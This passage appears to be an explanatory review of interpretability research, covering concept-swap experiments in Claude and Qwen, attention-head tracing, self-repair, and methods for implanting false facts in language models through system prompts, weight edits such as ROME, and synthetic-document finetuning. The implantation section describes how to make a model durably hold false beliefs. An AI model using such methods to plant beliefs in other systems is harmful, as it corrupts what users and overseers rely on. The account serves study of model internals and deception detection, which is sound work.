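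The arithmetic problem demonstrates this more neatly. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the answer 70 (63 + 7) became much more likely, and when they replaced 21 with 63, the answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7) became much more likely. The vector for 63 can't contain the answer, because the same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. The researchers could also change the operation, and replacing "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70 (21 × 3 + 7).

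Some of the researchers' other examples are more open to doubt. Claude completed "The soldier marched into the night," with a line ending in "the coming fight". When they replaced the concept "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light". They take this as a sign of planning because the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. They may well be right, but a push towards "light" might also bring up "morning" by association.

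In another test, Claude saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. It was then told whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. The lens showed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping these strategies between the two prompts flipped the choice in both cases. The word "switch" is connected to the letter B only through the previous choice, so association is a poor explanation for this result.

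### Which part of the representation does the work

Every edit described so far has used J-lens vectors. The same concept could be present in the rest of the activation, and editing that part might work as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a second kind of vector for each unstated concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Because the questions varied, no single answer should dominate the result.

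They split each of these vectors into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part explained only about 10% to 15% of the variance. They then tested swaps along each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What they swapped | New answer came top |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
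| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the concept's J-space coordinates at their values from the unedited run. The success rate then fell from 28% to 6%, so the remainder mostly worked by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

This is one of the most useful controls in the study. Splitting an edit into parts shows that a small part carries most of the effect, as Gao and colleagues found for the letters A, B and C. Here, though, the influential part looks like the concept rather than an accident of the answer format. Judging a representation by its size would also be misleading, since 85% to 90% of the variance lay in the part that had less effect.

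The contrast was sharper when the researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping along J-lens vectors brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. Swapping the J-space part of an averaged vector did so in 59%, and swapping the remainder did so in 5%. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, swapping the remainder had no effect.

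Neither experiment tests the two parts on several questions about the same concept. The J-space part or the remainder might contain one component that affects capitals and another that affects currencies. To find out, researchers would need to apply each part to the same set of questions and score how often it changes all the answers.

### Lookup or association?

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote several of the studies discussed earlier, wrote another of the invited reviews. He finds the evidence for a kind of working memory in Claude compelling, but considers a rival explanation for the factual questions. The model may arrive at Paris by adding a general "Frenchness" to a general "capital city", without ever looking up the capital of France.

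To see how this would work, suppose the output vectors are sums. Let f stand for Frenchness, c for Chineseness, k for capitals and l for languages, and let

w_Paris = f + k, w_Beijing = c + k, w_French = f + l, w_Chinese = c + l.

If we add c − f to the activation, the logit of "Beijing" rises relative to "Paris" by

(w_Beijing − w_Paris)·(c − f) = |c − f|².

"Chinese" rises relative to "French" by exactly the same amount. The question supplies k or l, the edit supplies c, and both answers are correct without any lookup.

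Frenchness would still be a shared variable, because both answers depend on it, so the rival explanation doesn't support the separate-parts explanation. But the variable would be something looser than a country. A loose association with France could produce "Paris" and "French", but would be less likely to produce answers that aren't distinctively French, such as the number of countries that border France. Questions with numerical answers would therefore be a good addition to the test.

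Nanda thinks the rival explanation is unlikely for Claude. If "France" and "Paris" both just expressed Frenchness, swapping either one should work about equally well in the same layers. But in Claude's middle layers, swapping the unstated concept worked much better than swapping the answer.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia got different results when they repeated several of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens computed from 25 passages. They swapped the intermediate concepts and, as a control, also swapped the answers directly. On two-hop factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout, though the two swaps were about equally effective on some individual prompts. Nanda suspects the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are related by simple addition.

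The replication had more success with swaps on the multilingual questions and on prompts with typing errors, and these results are hard to explain as pushes towards the next word. When the model had to name something it had chosen, swaps had a weak effect in the right direction. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. That is reasonable, but the arithmetic result, the best evidence against hidden answers, so far comes only from Claude.

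The Qwen results also make the country swaps in Claude harder to interpret. Countries account for 42 of the 76 successes, and they are the category where association is most plausible. Gurnee and colleagues compared the depth of intermediate and answer swaps for two-hop questions. Running the same comparison on "The capital of France is" would be much more informative than testing another country.

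### Tasks that the swap did not change

The theory behind the J-space predicts that the swap should not affect some uses of a concept. Gurnee and colleagues expected well-practised processing, such as writing fluent text, to run without the J-space. They tested this on eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a passage in Spanish, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and gave Claude several tasks.

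| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

The text for the last task was Spanish with a French sentence inserted, and Claude still noticed the French sentence. Across the eight passages, the first four kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often during all the tasks.

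They did the same with the number of characters in a line, in the experiment with the counts of 46 and 65 described near the start of the report. When asked only for the first letter of the count, Claude normally answered "F", for forty-six, but after the swap it answered "S", even though it never had to state a number. An exact shift from the forties to the sixties would have turned 46 into 66, so 65 was off by one. Across eleven passages, the reported count and its first letter reliably followed the swap, but the line breaks did not.

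Removing the J-space had a similarly uneven effect. At each position, the researchers ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors, excluding those for words the model was likely to say next. The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero. Claude could still classify sentiment, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on maths problems fell less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate steps internally.

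### Two carriers, two concepts or an incomplete edit

If a swap changes the language Claude names but not the language it writes in, we need to check that the swap was complete before concluding that Claude has two representations of the language.

In the language experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the tokens of the question. The passage kept its original activations, and later tokens could still read them through attention. Those activations may be all that Claude needs to continue in Spanish or to notice a French sentence. The result would then depend on where Claude gets the information for each task, and would be little evidence of whether the tasks use a different variable. Repeating the experiment with the swap applied to the passage as well would settle this.

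The character experiment has the opposite problem. The researchers did make the swap at every position, but when Claude was merely continuing the text, the lens detected almost no numbers to swap. By the formula for the edit's size, the swap can hardly have changed the activations, so the same procedure produced different edits in the two tasks. The experiment still shows that Claude can break lines correctly without a count in the J-space, since there was none. It doesn't show how changing such a count would affect the line breaks if one were present.

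If better edits gave the same results, one possibility would be that Claude holds two copies of the count, one in the J-space and one elsewhere. Nanda gives a reason to expect this. When a concept has many uses, it is useful to have a shared direction that many computations can read and write, much as programmers write one module that many programs can call. That reason doesn't apply to information that only one computation needs. The line-break count might be used by only one computation until a question about it makes Claude write it into the J-space.

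There is some evidence for two carriers even among the factual questions. Gurnee and colleagues list recall of a single fact among the tasks Claude can mostly still do without the J-space. Yet swaps very reliably changed the answers to single-fact questions such as "The capital of France is". Both can be true if the J-space is sufficient to change the answer but not necessary for producing it, which is the distinction Heimersheim and Nanda draw between patching and ablation. Claude would then have another route from "France" to "Paris", which the swapped-in "China" would override, and the capital question wouldn't depend on the shared variable alone.

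The other possibility is that the two representations have different contents. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment with no edit. The researchers showed Claude some JavaScript code and told it to imagine that it was written in Python. The word "python" became much more active in the lens. A separate probe for real Python code, from which they had removed the J-space part, stayed roughly where it was, although real Python code moved it by several standard deviations. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

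An ordinary instruction made the J-space and the probe give different readings, whereas two copies of one variable should agree unless somebody edits one of them. The J-space seems to hold the language Claude is thinking about, while the probe tracks the language the code is in. The probe evidence has a common weakness, since nothing shows that later layers use what the probe detects.

If the Spanish passages work the same way, the unchanged continuation may be a success, because swapping the language under discussion should change the answers to questions about that language but not the language the text is written in. Whether the continuation counts as a failure or as evidence of selectivity then depends on which concept the researchers meant to edit, as with the continent in RAVEL.

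Another experiment suggests that even the J-space's "France" may have more than one function. Claude read sentences that implied a concept, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. The researchers then ablated the vector for the implied concept in two separate ranges of layers. Ablating it in late layers made Claude less likely to name France under both instructions. Ablating it in earlier layers didn't affect Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Across 63 such items, the early vector mattered for avoiding the concept and the late one for saying it. A swap that covers both ranges would change both behaviours and make them look like uses of a single state.

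It is still unclear how far the concept's range of uses extends. Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space serves tasks that need flexible reasoning and is unnecessary for automatic ones. This correctly predicted the results for clear cases like fluent continuation, but they concede that they can't tell in advance which kind an arbitrary task will be. They also suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. Under that definition, no unchanged readout could count against the theory. In a better test, people would sort new tasks into flexible and automatic ones before anyone runs the swap. Researchers would also look for the reverse effect, where an edit outside the J-space changes the language of the continuation but not the language the model names.

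## Tracing which attention heads read the edited direction

If replacing France with China changes both the capital and the language a model names, the two answers may depend on the same part of the edit or on different parts. Asking the model more questions won't always show which is true. Researchers can also look for the attention heads that respond to the edit and work out which part of it each head uses.

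### How a head reads a direction

Two of a head's matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies and how it writes the result. Two others determine where it looks. W_Q turns the stream at the head's own position i into a *query*, and W_K turns the stream at each position j into a *key*. The head scores each position by how well its key matches the query,

s_ij = (W_Q x_i)·(W_K x_j) / √m,

where m is the number of dimensions the head works in. Softmax then turns the scores into the attention weights A_ij.

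An edit v can affect a head in three ways. Adding v at position i changes the query there by W_Q v, which changes how the head distributes its attention from i. Adding v at position j changes the key by W_K v, so j attracts more or less attention. It also changes the value by W_V v, so the head copies different information from j. If all three products are close to zero, the head doesn't read v.

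### Path patching

A head's output can also change when the head doesn't read the edit, because an earlier head read it and wrote the result into the stream. *Path patching* rules this out by giving the edit to one head alone:

1. Run the model without the edit and save the output of every head.
2. Run it again with the edit added to the input of one head, and hold all the other heads at their saved outputs.
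3. Check whether that head's output has changed. If it has, the head reads the edit directly.

Researchers then let the later layers recompute to measure the effect on the answer. They can also feed the edit into only the head's query, key or value computation.

Suppose the stream has three coordinates and starts as (1, 2, 0). Head A copies the first coordinate into the third, and head B, in a later layer, outputs the third. Both heads attend only to this position. Without an edit, A outputs 1, the stream becomes (1, 2, 1), and B outputs 1. Now let the edit add 4 to the first coordinate.

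| Where the edit goes | A's output | B's output |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 1 |
| The whole stream | 5 | 5 |
| A's input only, B recomputed | 5 | 5 |
| B's input only | 1 | 1 |

The edit affects head B only through head A. When only B receives the edit, its input is (5, 2, 1) and it still outputs 1, even though both heads seem to read the first coordinate after an edit to the whole stream.

Path patching alone doesn't show whether a head that carries the capital and a head that carries the language read the same part of an edit. To check, researchers can use the capital head's matrices to calculate which part of the edit it can read, then give only that part to the language head. If the language head responds about as strongly as it did to the whole edit, the two heads read the same part. This is unlikely to happen by chance, because if the heads were unrelated and each read 128 dimensions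 of an 8,192-dimensional residual stream, the language head would pick up only about 1/64 of the squared length of what the capital head can read.

### How widely J-lens vectors connect

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly J-lens vectors in general connect to the model's weights, rather than following one edit through particular heads.

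They first gave the next layer's MLP a single vector of length 1 and divided the length of its output by the median output length for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio was about 1 in the first third of the model and rose to roughly 10 in the middle layers. For comparison, they tested the directions that individual neurons in the preceding MLP write to, and the ratio stayed near 1 throughout.

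A large output could come from a few very sensitive neurons, so they also measured how many neurons were involved. They sorted sparse autoencoder features into six bands by how closely each feature aligned with a small number of J-lens vectors, and took 2,000 features from each band. For each MLP neuron, they found the feature most similar to its input weights. If alignment made no difference, each band would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early part of the middle layers, the most aligned band contained the best match for 42% of neurons, and the least aligned band for 6%.

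J-lens vectors connected more strongly to the value and output matrices of attention heads than to the query and key matrices. Heads therefore seem to carry these vectors between positions more than they use them to determine which positions to attend to. Gurnee and colleagues also disabled the 1% of heads in the middle layers that copied J-lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. The rate at which Claude reported an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

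These figures make it plausible that many components read the same vectors, but they are weaker evidence for shared variables than they look. The lens's selection method, which concerned Butlin and his co-authors, also favours vectors with strong connections. A vector that bundles separate parts would also connect to many components. For example, the vector (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine of 0.71 with a neuron that reads only the first coordinate, and the same with one that reads only the second. Since the measurements average over thousands of vectors, they don't show whether the heads that retrieve capitals and currencies read the same part of "France".

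### Heads that serve more than one task

In an early study of reuse, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, using path patching to find the important attention heads for each. In the first task, the model has to finish a sentence about two people with the right name. In the second, the prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

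In both tasks, the model first detects a repeated word, and "mover heads" then copy a word from earlier in the text. The repetition marks a word to ignore in the names task and helps the mover heads find the right object in the colours task. Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, which gave 32 heads across the two tasks. Of these, 25 (78%) served both. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads.

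The main difference was that four heads which suppress wrong names did not help with colours. Three of them were active, but they spread their suppression over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues made the four heads act as they do with names, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This adjustment has to specify which colours are wrong, so the rise in accuracy is not very surprising. It is more informative that later heads responded as expected from the name task.

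Two tasks can share a head without sharing a variable. The mover heads copy names in one task and colours in the other, and a 64-dimensional head has enough dimensions to read both. Some of the best early evidence for a reusable signal, rather than just a reusable head, came from Feng and Steinhardt's 2024 paper *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* When a text mentions a green square and a blue circle, a model has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. They found that models attach matching vectors to each object and its attribute, and that these vectors work as tags that can link other pairs too.

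More recently, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* identified attention heads whose outputs, translated into words, describe the task. The same heads were active whether the prompt explained the task or gave examples of it, and their level of activity partly explained why some prompts worked better than others.

### Heads that filter lists

Researchers can show that a shared head reads a shared variable by transplanting what the head uses in one prompt into another. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, using prompts that ask a model to pick an item from a list. Among the 5,120 heads in Llama-70B, they found 79 that pick out the items matching a description such as "fruit". They call these *filter heads*.

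As a small example of how such a head could work, suppose the key for "peach" is (3, 0), the key for "scooter" is (0, 3) and the key for "phone" is (0, 0). When the task in the prompt is to find a vehicle, the head's query is (0, 1). If we leave out the division by √m, the scores are 0 for the peach, 3 for the scooter and 0 for the phone, and softmax gives the scooter 91% of the attention. If we replace the query with (1, 0), taken from a prompt where the task is to find a fruit, the peach gets 91% of the attention instead.

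Sharma and colleagues copied the queries of all 79 heads from a prompt such as "find the fruit" into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. In 86% of cases, the model then ranked the fruit in the new list highest among the items. Copying the queries of 79 random heads never produced this result. The copied queries still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit, so they did not just encode the original answer.

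They had found the heads using only categories of objects, so other kinds of description were a held-out test:

| What the prompt asks for | Success after copying the queries |
|---|---|
| A type of object | 86% |
| A person with a given profession | 84% |
| A landmark in a given country | 58% |
| A person of a given nationality | 50% |
| A word that rhymes with another | 4% |

The near-total failure on rhymes shows that the heads filter by meaning and don't handle every kind of selection. The weaker results for landmarks and nationalities may come from the keys. Success rose by about ten points when the prompt first told the model to recall where the landmarks were or where the people came from.

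The format of the list mattered little. In Gemma-27B, copying queries worked 82% of the time between lists on a single line, 81% from a single line to bullet points, and 83% from bullet points to a single line. Across all combinations of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, the rate was between 76% and 85%, which an edit that always favoured the same words could not achieve.

To test the keys, Sharma and colleagues copied the "fruit" queries as before, but also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item 78% of the time. This supports the idea that the query specifies what to look for and the keys encode what each item is.

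The heads were also necessary for only some tasks. Sharma and colleagues found a set of filter heads in Llama-70B for each of six tasks, then disabled them on examples the model had answered correctly.

| Task | Filter heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick its letter in multiple choice | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 13.1% | 97.3% |
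| Pick the last match | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Heads found with one of the first four tasks mostly worked on the other three but failed on counting. To count the vehicles in a list, a model surely needs some representation of which items are vehicles, but it doesn't seem to depend much on these heads to use it.

The order of the prompt can change which mechanism the model uses. When the question came before the list, copying queries between prompts almost never worked. Sharma and colleagues suggest that in this case the model checks each item as it reads it and stores a mark on the items that match. To remove any such marks, they replaced each item's activations with activations for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but stayed at 96% when it came last. Someone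 who put the question first and edited only the filter heads' queries could easily conclude that the model had no reusable representation of "fruit".

The transplants are strong evidence that the queries carry a reusable description. It is less certain that all 79 heads read one variable, because Sharma and colleagues copied all 79 queries at once. One head might contribute "edible" and another "grows on trees". A better test would be to find a single small change to the residual stream that turns all 79 queries from "vehicle" to "fruit", and then check whether it works on formats that weren't used to find it.

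### When other components undo an edit

Sharma and colleagues found that copying the query of one filter head often did not change the answer, partly because other heads counteracted the edit. This is *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for a change to an earlier one. A readout may therefore stay the same even though it normally depends on what the researchers edited.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with what happens when they replace the head's output:

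self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and replacing its output with its output on an unrelated text removes this contribution. If the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3, or 60% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that no single percentage describes it well. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, so removing a head that had helped the right answer made that answer more likely.

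Part of the effect comes from normalisation, which divides the final stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. The logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other head or neuron changed its output. By a rough measure, normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average.

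Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If the head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda tested one late head in Llama-7B on the tokens where it contributed most. In over 40% of these cases, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution.

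Attention heads can also compensate when other heads are disabled, an effect called self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) disabled the three main heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 Small and found that two heads that normally suppress names accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads contributed through a different mechanism.

The backup heads may even be evidence for a shared variable. Rushing and Nanda report that when the backup heads receive the stream that the main name-copying heads normally read, they start copying names too. Both groups therefore seem to respond to the same signal, and the backups may normally stay inactive because the main heads have already copied the name. This backup behavior would hide the effect of disabling one head, but editing the signal itself should affect both groups.

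Researchers can check for self-repair by holding all the later heads and MLPs at their original outputs. If an intervention changes the answer only when these are held fixed, later components were compensating. Researchers can also hold the normalisation factor fixed to isolate its effect. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing a head's output with zero, which can change the length of the residual stream a lot, and suggest path patching instead of patching whole components. Sharma and colleagues dealt with self-repair by learning which heads to edit together. All these checks can put the model into unusual states, so a result is more convincing if it appears under several of them.

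Self-repair should be less of a problem for an edit to the residual stream itself, since every later head at that position reads the edited version. But heads can still read the old information from unedited positions, as may have happened with the Spanish passages.

### Are the heads independent evidence?

If one edit moves all 79 filter heads as predicted, it would be a mistake to treat this as 79 separate confirmations. When n measurements all have the same correlation r with each other, their average is worth only

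n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent measurements. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the 79 heads would be worth about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth only nine.

Heads in the same model may respond similarly to the edit for several reasons. They read the same stream, so any fault in the edit affects them all. Later heads also respond to what earlier heads write, though path patching can remove this influence. Training also adjusted all the heads together, so several may have learned to do the same job. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues) tested heads that retrieve facts from company filings, using eight tasks and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Disabling the heads for one task generally also reduced performance on the other tasks within the same model.

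Heads provide more independent evidence when they use the concept in different ways. Suppose one head reads "France" through its values to copy information about the country to the end of a sentence, and another reads it through its queries to find a French name. An edit that only makes the model more likely to say "Beijing" is unlikely to produce the right change in both. Heads that should not respond to the edit are also useful, for the same reason as the question about Germany.

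Other models provide even more independent evidence, but on a different question. Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in two Llama and two Gemma models, with success rates of 82% to 86% for types of object. This suggests that training on text often produces such heads. It doesn't show that answers about the capital and the currency rely on one representation of France in any of these models, because that depends on how each model's heads read its residual stream.

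## Editing a fact and testing what follows from it

Steering and patching change a model's activations for only one run. Researchers can also try to make a model accept a false fact across runs by changing its weights or its standing instructions. Every later answer then comes from a model with the false fact in place, so researchers can test for anything the fact implies.

Suppose researchers edit a model so that the musician Prince has a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use this example to illustrate six kinds of test:

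| Question about | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| Carminowe's siblings | Include Prince |
| The professions of Prince's siblings | Include Carminowe's profession |
| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | Include Carminowe |
| The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson (Prince's full name) | Include Carminowe |
| Prince's other siblings | Still include Tyka Nelson |
| Prince's mother | Stay the same |

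A coherent effect requires the first four answers to change, and selectivity requires Tyka Nelson and the mother to stay.

### Three ways to implant a fact

The simplest way to give a model a false fact is to state it in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The weights stay the same, and the model retrieves the false fact from the prompt through attention.

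A targeted weight edit changes the part of the network that seems to store the fact. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022. It treats a matrix W inside one MLP as a lookup table, which takes in a vector k, the key, and returns Wk. ROME finds the key k\* that the model computes at the subject's name and a value v\* that would make it name the new object. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, give the new matrix as

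Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

and C describes how keys vary over ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. If C is the identity matrix and k has the same length as k\* but a cosine of 0.5 with it, the output shifts by half as much. An unusual wording may therefore trigger only part of the edit, and a question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records", which never names Prince, may not trigger it at all.

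The third method is *synthetic document finetuning*. Researchers use a language model to write thousands of news articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the false fact as true, then continue training the target model on them.

### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

Early tests of weight edits checked whether a model gave the new answer, gave it again when the question was reworded, and still answered unrelated questions correctly. ROME did well on these tests. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) then tested questions that take several steps. For example, an edit that makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson should also change the model's answer when it is asked who the prime minister is married to.

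After ROME edits, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J recalled 88% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions, compared with 40.5% before editing. The scoring was lenient, since the model only had to answer one of three wordings of each question correctly. In 85% of cases it could state every fact in the chain separately, so missing facts don't explain the low score. When it wrote out its reasoning, it answered 19.9% of the questions.

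Cohen and colleagues found failures of both coherence and selectivity. They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions the model could answer beforehand. Even so, average accuracy after weight edits ranged from 38% to 66% across models and datasets. Using another name for the subject caused few errors. But after ROME edits, GPT-2 XL got only 27% of the logical consequences right, and 38% of the facts about the subject that should have stayed the same.

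Cohen and colleagues got the best results with a much simpler method, which was to state the new fact before the question in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On LLaMA 7B, this beat ROME by 29 points. If agreement across implied facts were all that mattered, a sentence in the prompt would be a better edit than a change to the weights.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether such agreement amounts to belief. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with all three methods. The facts fell into four classes of plausibility:

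- *Events after the model's training data ends*, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- *Earlier events*, such as Kansas voters passing a 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. They actually rejected it.
- *Subtle technical errors*, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- *Egregious errors*, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law.

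For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They had Claude turn this description into 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For the weight edits, they split the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit, a newer method of the same type as ROME. For the third method, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

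One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it spread, Slocum and colleagues tested the model on a downstream task (writing code for a smart oven), a causal implication (explaining temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries) and a rough numerical estimate (what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment). Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

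They also challenged the model by warning it that its training had included something false, by asking it to find the error in a text that stated the false fact, and by having another model argue against the fact over four turns.

| Test | System prompt | Weight edit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, implications, estimates | Mostly fit the false fact | Mostly don't | Mostly fit the false fact |
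| Warning about false training | Large drop | Little belief left | Slight drop |
| Debate | Model often gives up the claim | Little belief left | Model mostly keeps the claim |

The documents generally succeeded, with egregious facts as the main exception. On most tests, a fact's plausibility to the original model, measured by the probability that model assigned to the false answer, explained about 60% of the variation in success.

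AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because such methods link one subject to one object, while Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a whole story. But giving AlphaEdit more rewritten versions of each claim didn't consistently help.

How well the model used the fact's implications depended heavily on the variety of the documents. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks and indirect reasoning, so testing only direct questions would have missed the difference.

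### Were the implications really held out?

The descriptions mentioned some of the false fact's consequences, so the prompt or the documents may already have contained answers to the tests. One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When Slocum and colleagues asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, both the prompted model and the document-trained model repeated details from the description. They cited the same invented scientists and the same invented hedge fund, whose predictions had supposedly improved by 23%.

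Mentioning a claim is also different from reasoning with it. In one test, the models estimated the tuition revenue of degree programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci theory and estimated $23 million. The weight-edited model didn't mention the theory and estimated $23.4 million. A judge would probably say only the first answer fitted the false fact, although the fact seems to have made little difference to the number. These are single examples, however, and the document-trained model estimated $66 million. A better test would use a quantity that the false fact changes by a known amount.

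Training on documents also made models bring up the subject where it wasn't relevant. After training on a false account of a drug for the disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. An edit like this affects many answers just because the model keeps bringing up the topic. Adding the web pages and putting a special label at the start of each document greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

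### Wide effects without belief

The system prompt changed answers across many tasks, but the change was easy to undo. In the Kansas example, the prompted model normally answered that the amendment had passed. When the researchers told it to answer from what it actually believed, it replied that voters had defeated the amendment. The document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%.

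The prompted model therefore still had the true result available. The wide effects may still have come from a shared variable, such as a single representation of the prompt's statements about Kansas. If so, the agreement across tasks would be good evidence that the variable exists, but poor evidence that the model treats its content as true.

The warning was a new instruction, and a prompted model might simply follow it in place of the old one. Slocum and colleagues partly addressed this possibility in another experiment. They told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true, then asked questions where the false answer would cause real harm. On subtle errors and earlier events, the prompted model gave up the claim much more often than the document-trained model did, without any instruction to doubt it.

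A model may have believed a claim that it later gives up. Models trained on documents asserting a false fact often changed their answers when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a detailed false account moved an unedited model about as far from true facts. Researchers therefore need to compare an implanted fact with the model's ordinary knowledge when both are challenged in the same way.

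Standard truth probes did not reveal the difference between the prompt and the documents. Slocum and colleagues trained the probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and checked that they transferred to other subjects. For both methods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except when the implanted claims were the most egregiously false.

A stricter probe did better. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects they left unedited. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe distinguished prompted claims from genuine knowledge. It also detected most false facts implanted with documents, but none of those about events after the training data ended and only two of the five about earlier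 events.

However, a detectable difference does not prove disbelief. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on how normal or surprising a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words for surprise more often than web pages did. The collapse under challenge is therefore stronger evidence about the prompted claims than the probe is.

### The inverse-cube law of gravity

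Gravity follows an inverse-square law, so doubling the distance between two objects reduces the force between them to a quarter. Under an inverse-cube law, the force would fall to an eighth, and planets could not keep stable orbits. If a model were edited to treat the inverse-cube law as true, much of its other information about astronomy would have to change to be consistent with it.

The document-trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. Its beliefs about gravity even affected its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues showed the model a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with it, it correctly identified the law as false.

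The request told the model that there was an error, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the model with the false Kansas fact received the same kind of request and missed the error. It quibbled about an abortion ban mentioned in the text and repeated that the amendment had passed.

The physics problems and the planet estimates both required the model to apply a law, while the critique required it to judge one, so more physics problems might never have exposed the conflict. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly notes that implanted beliefs may still be role-play or depend on context. In the gravity case, the model may have been role-playing when it solved the physics problems, or it may have held two incompatible laws and used a different one in each setting.

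### What the model learns next

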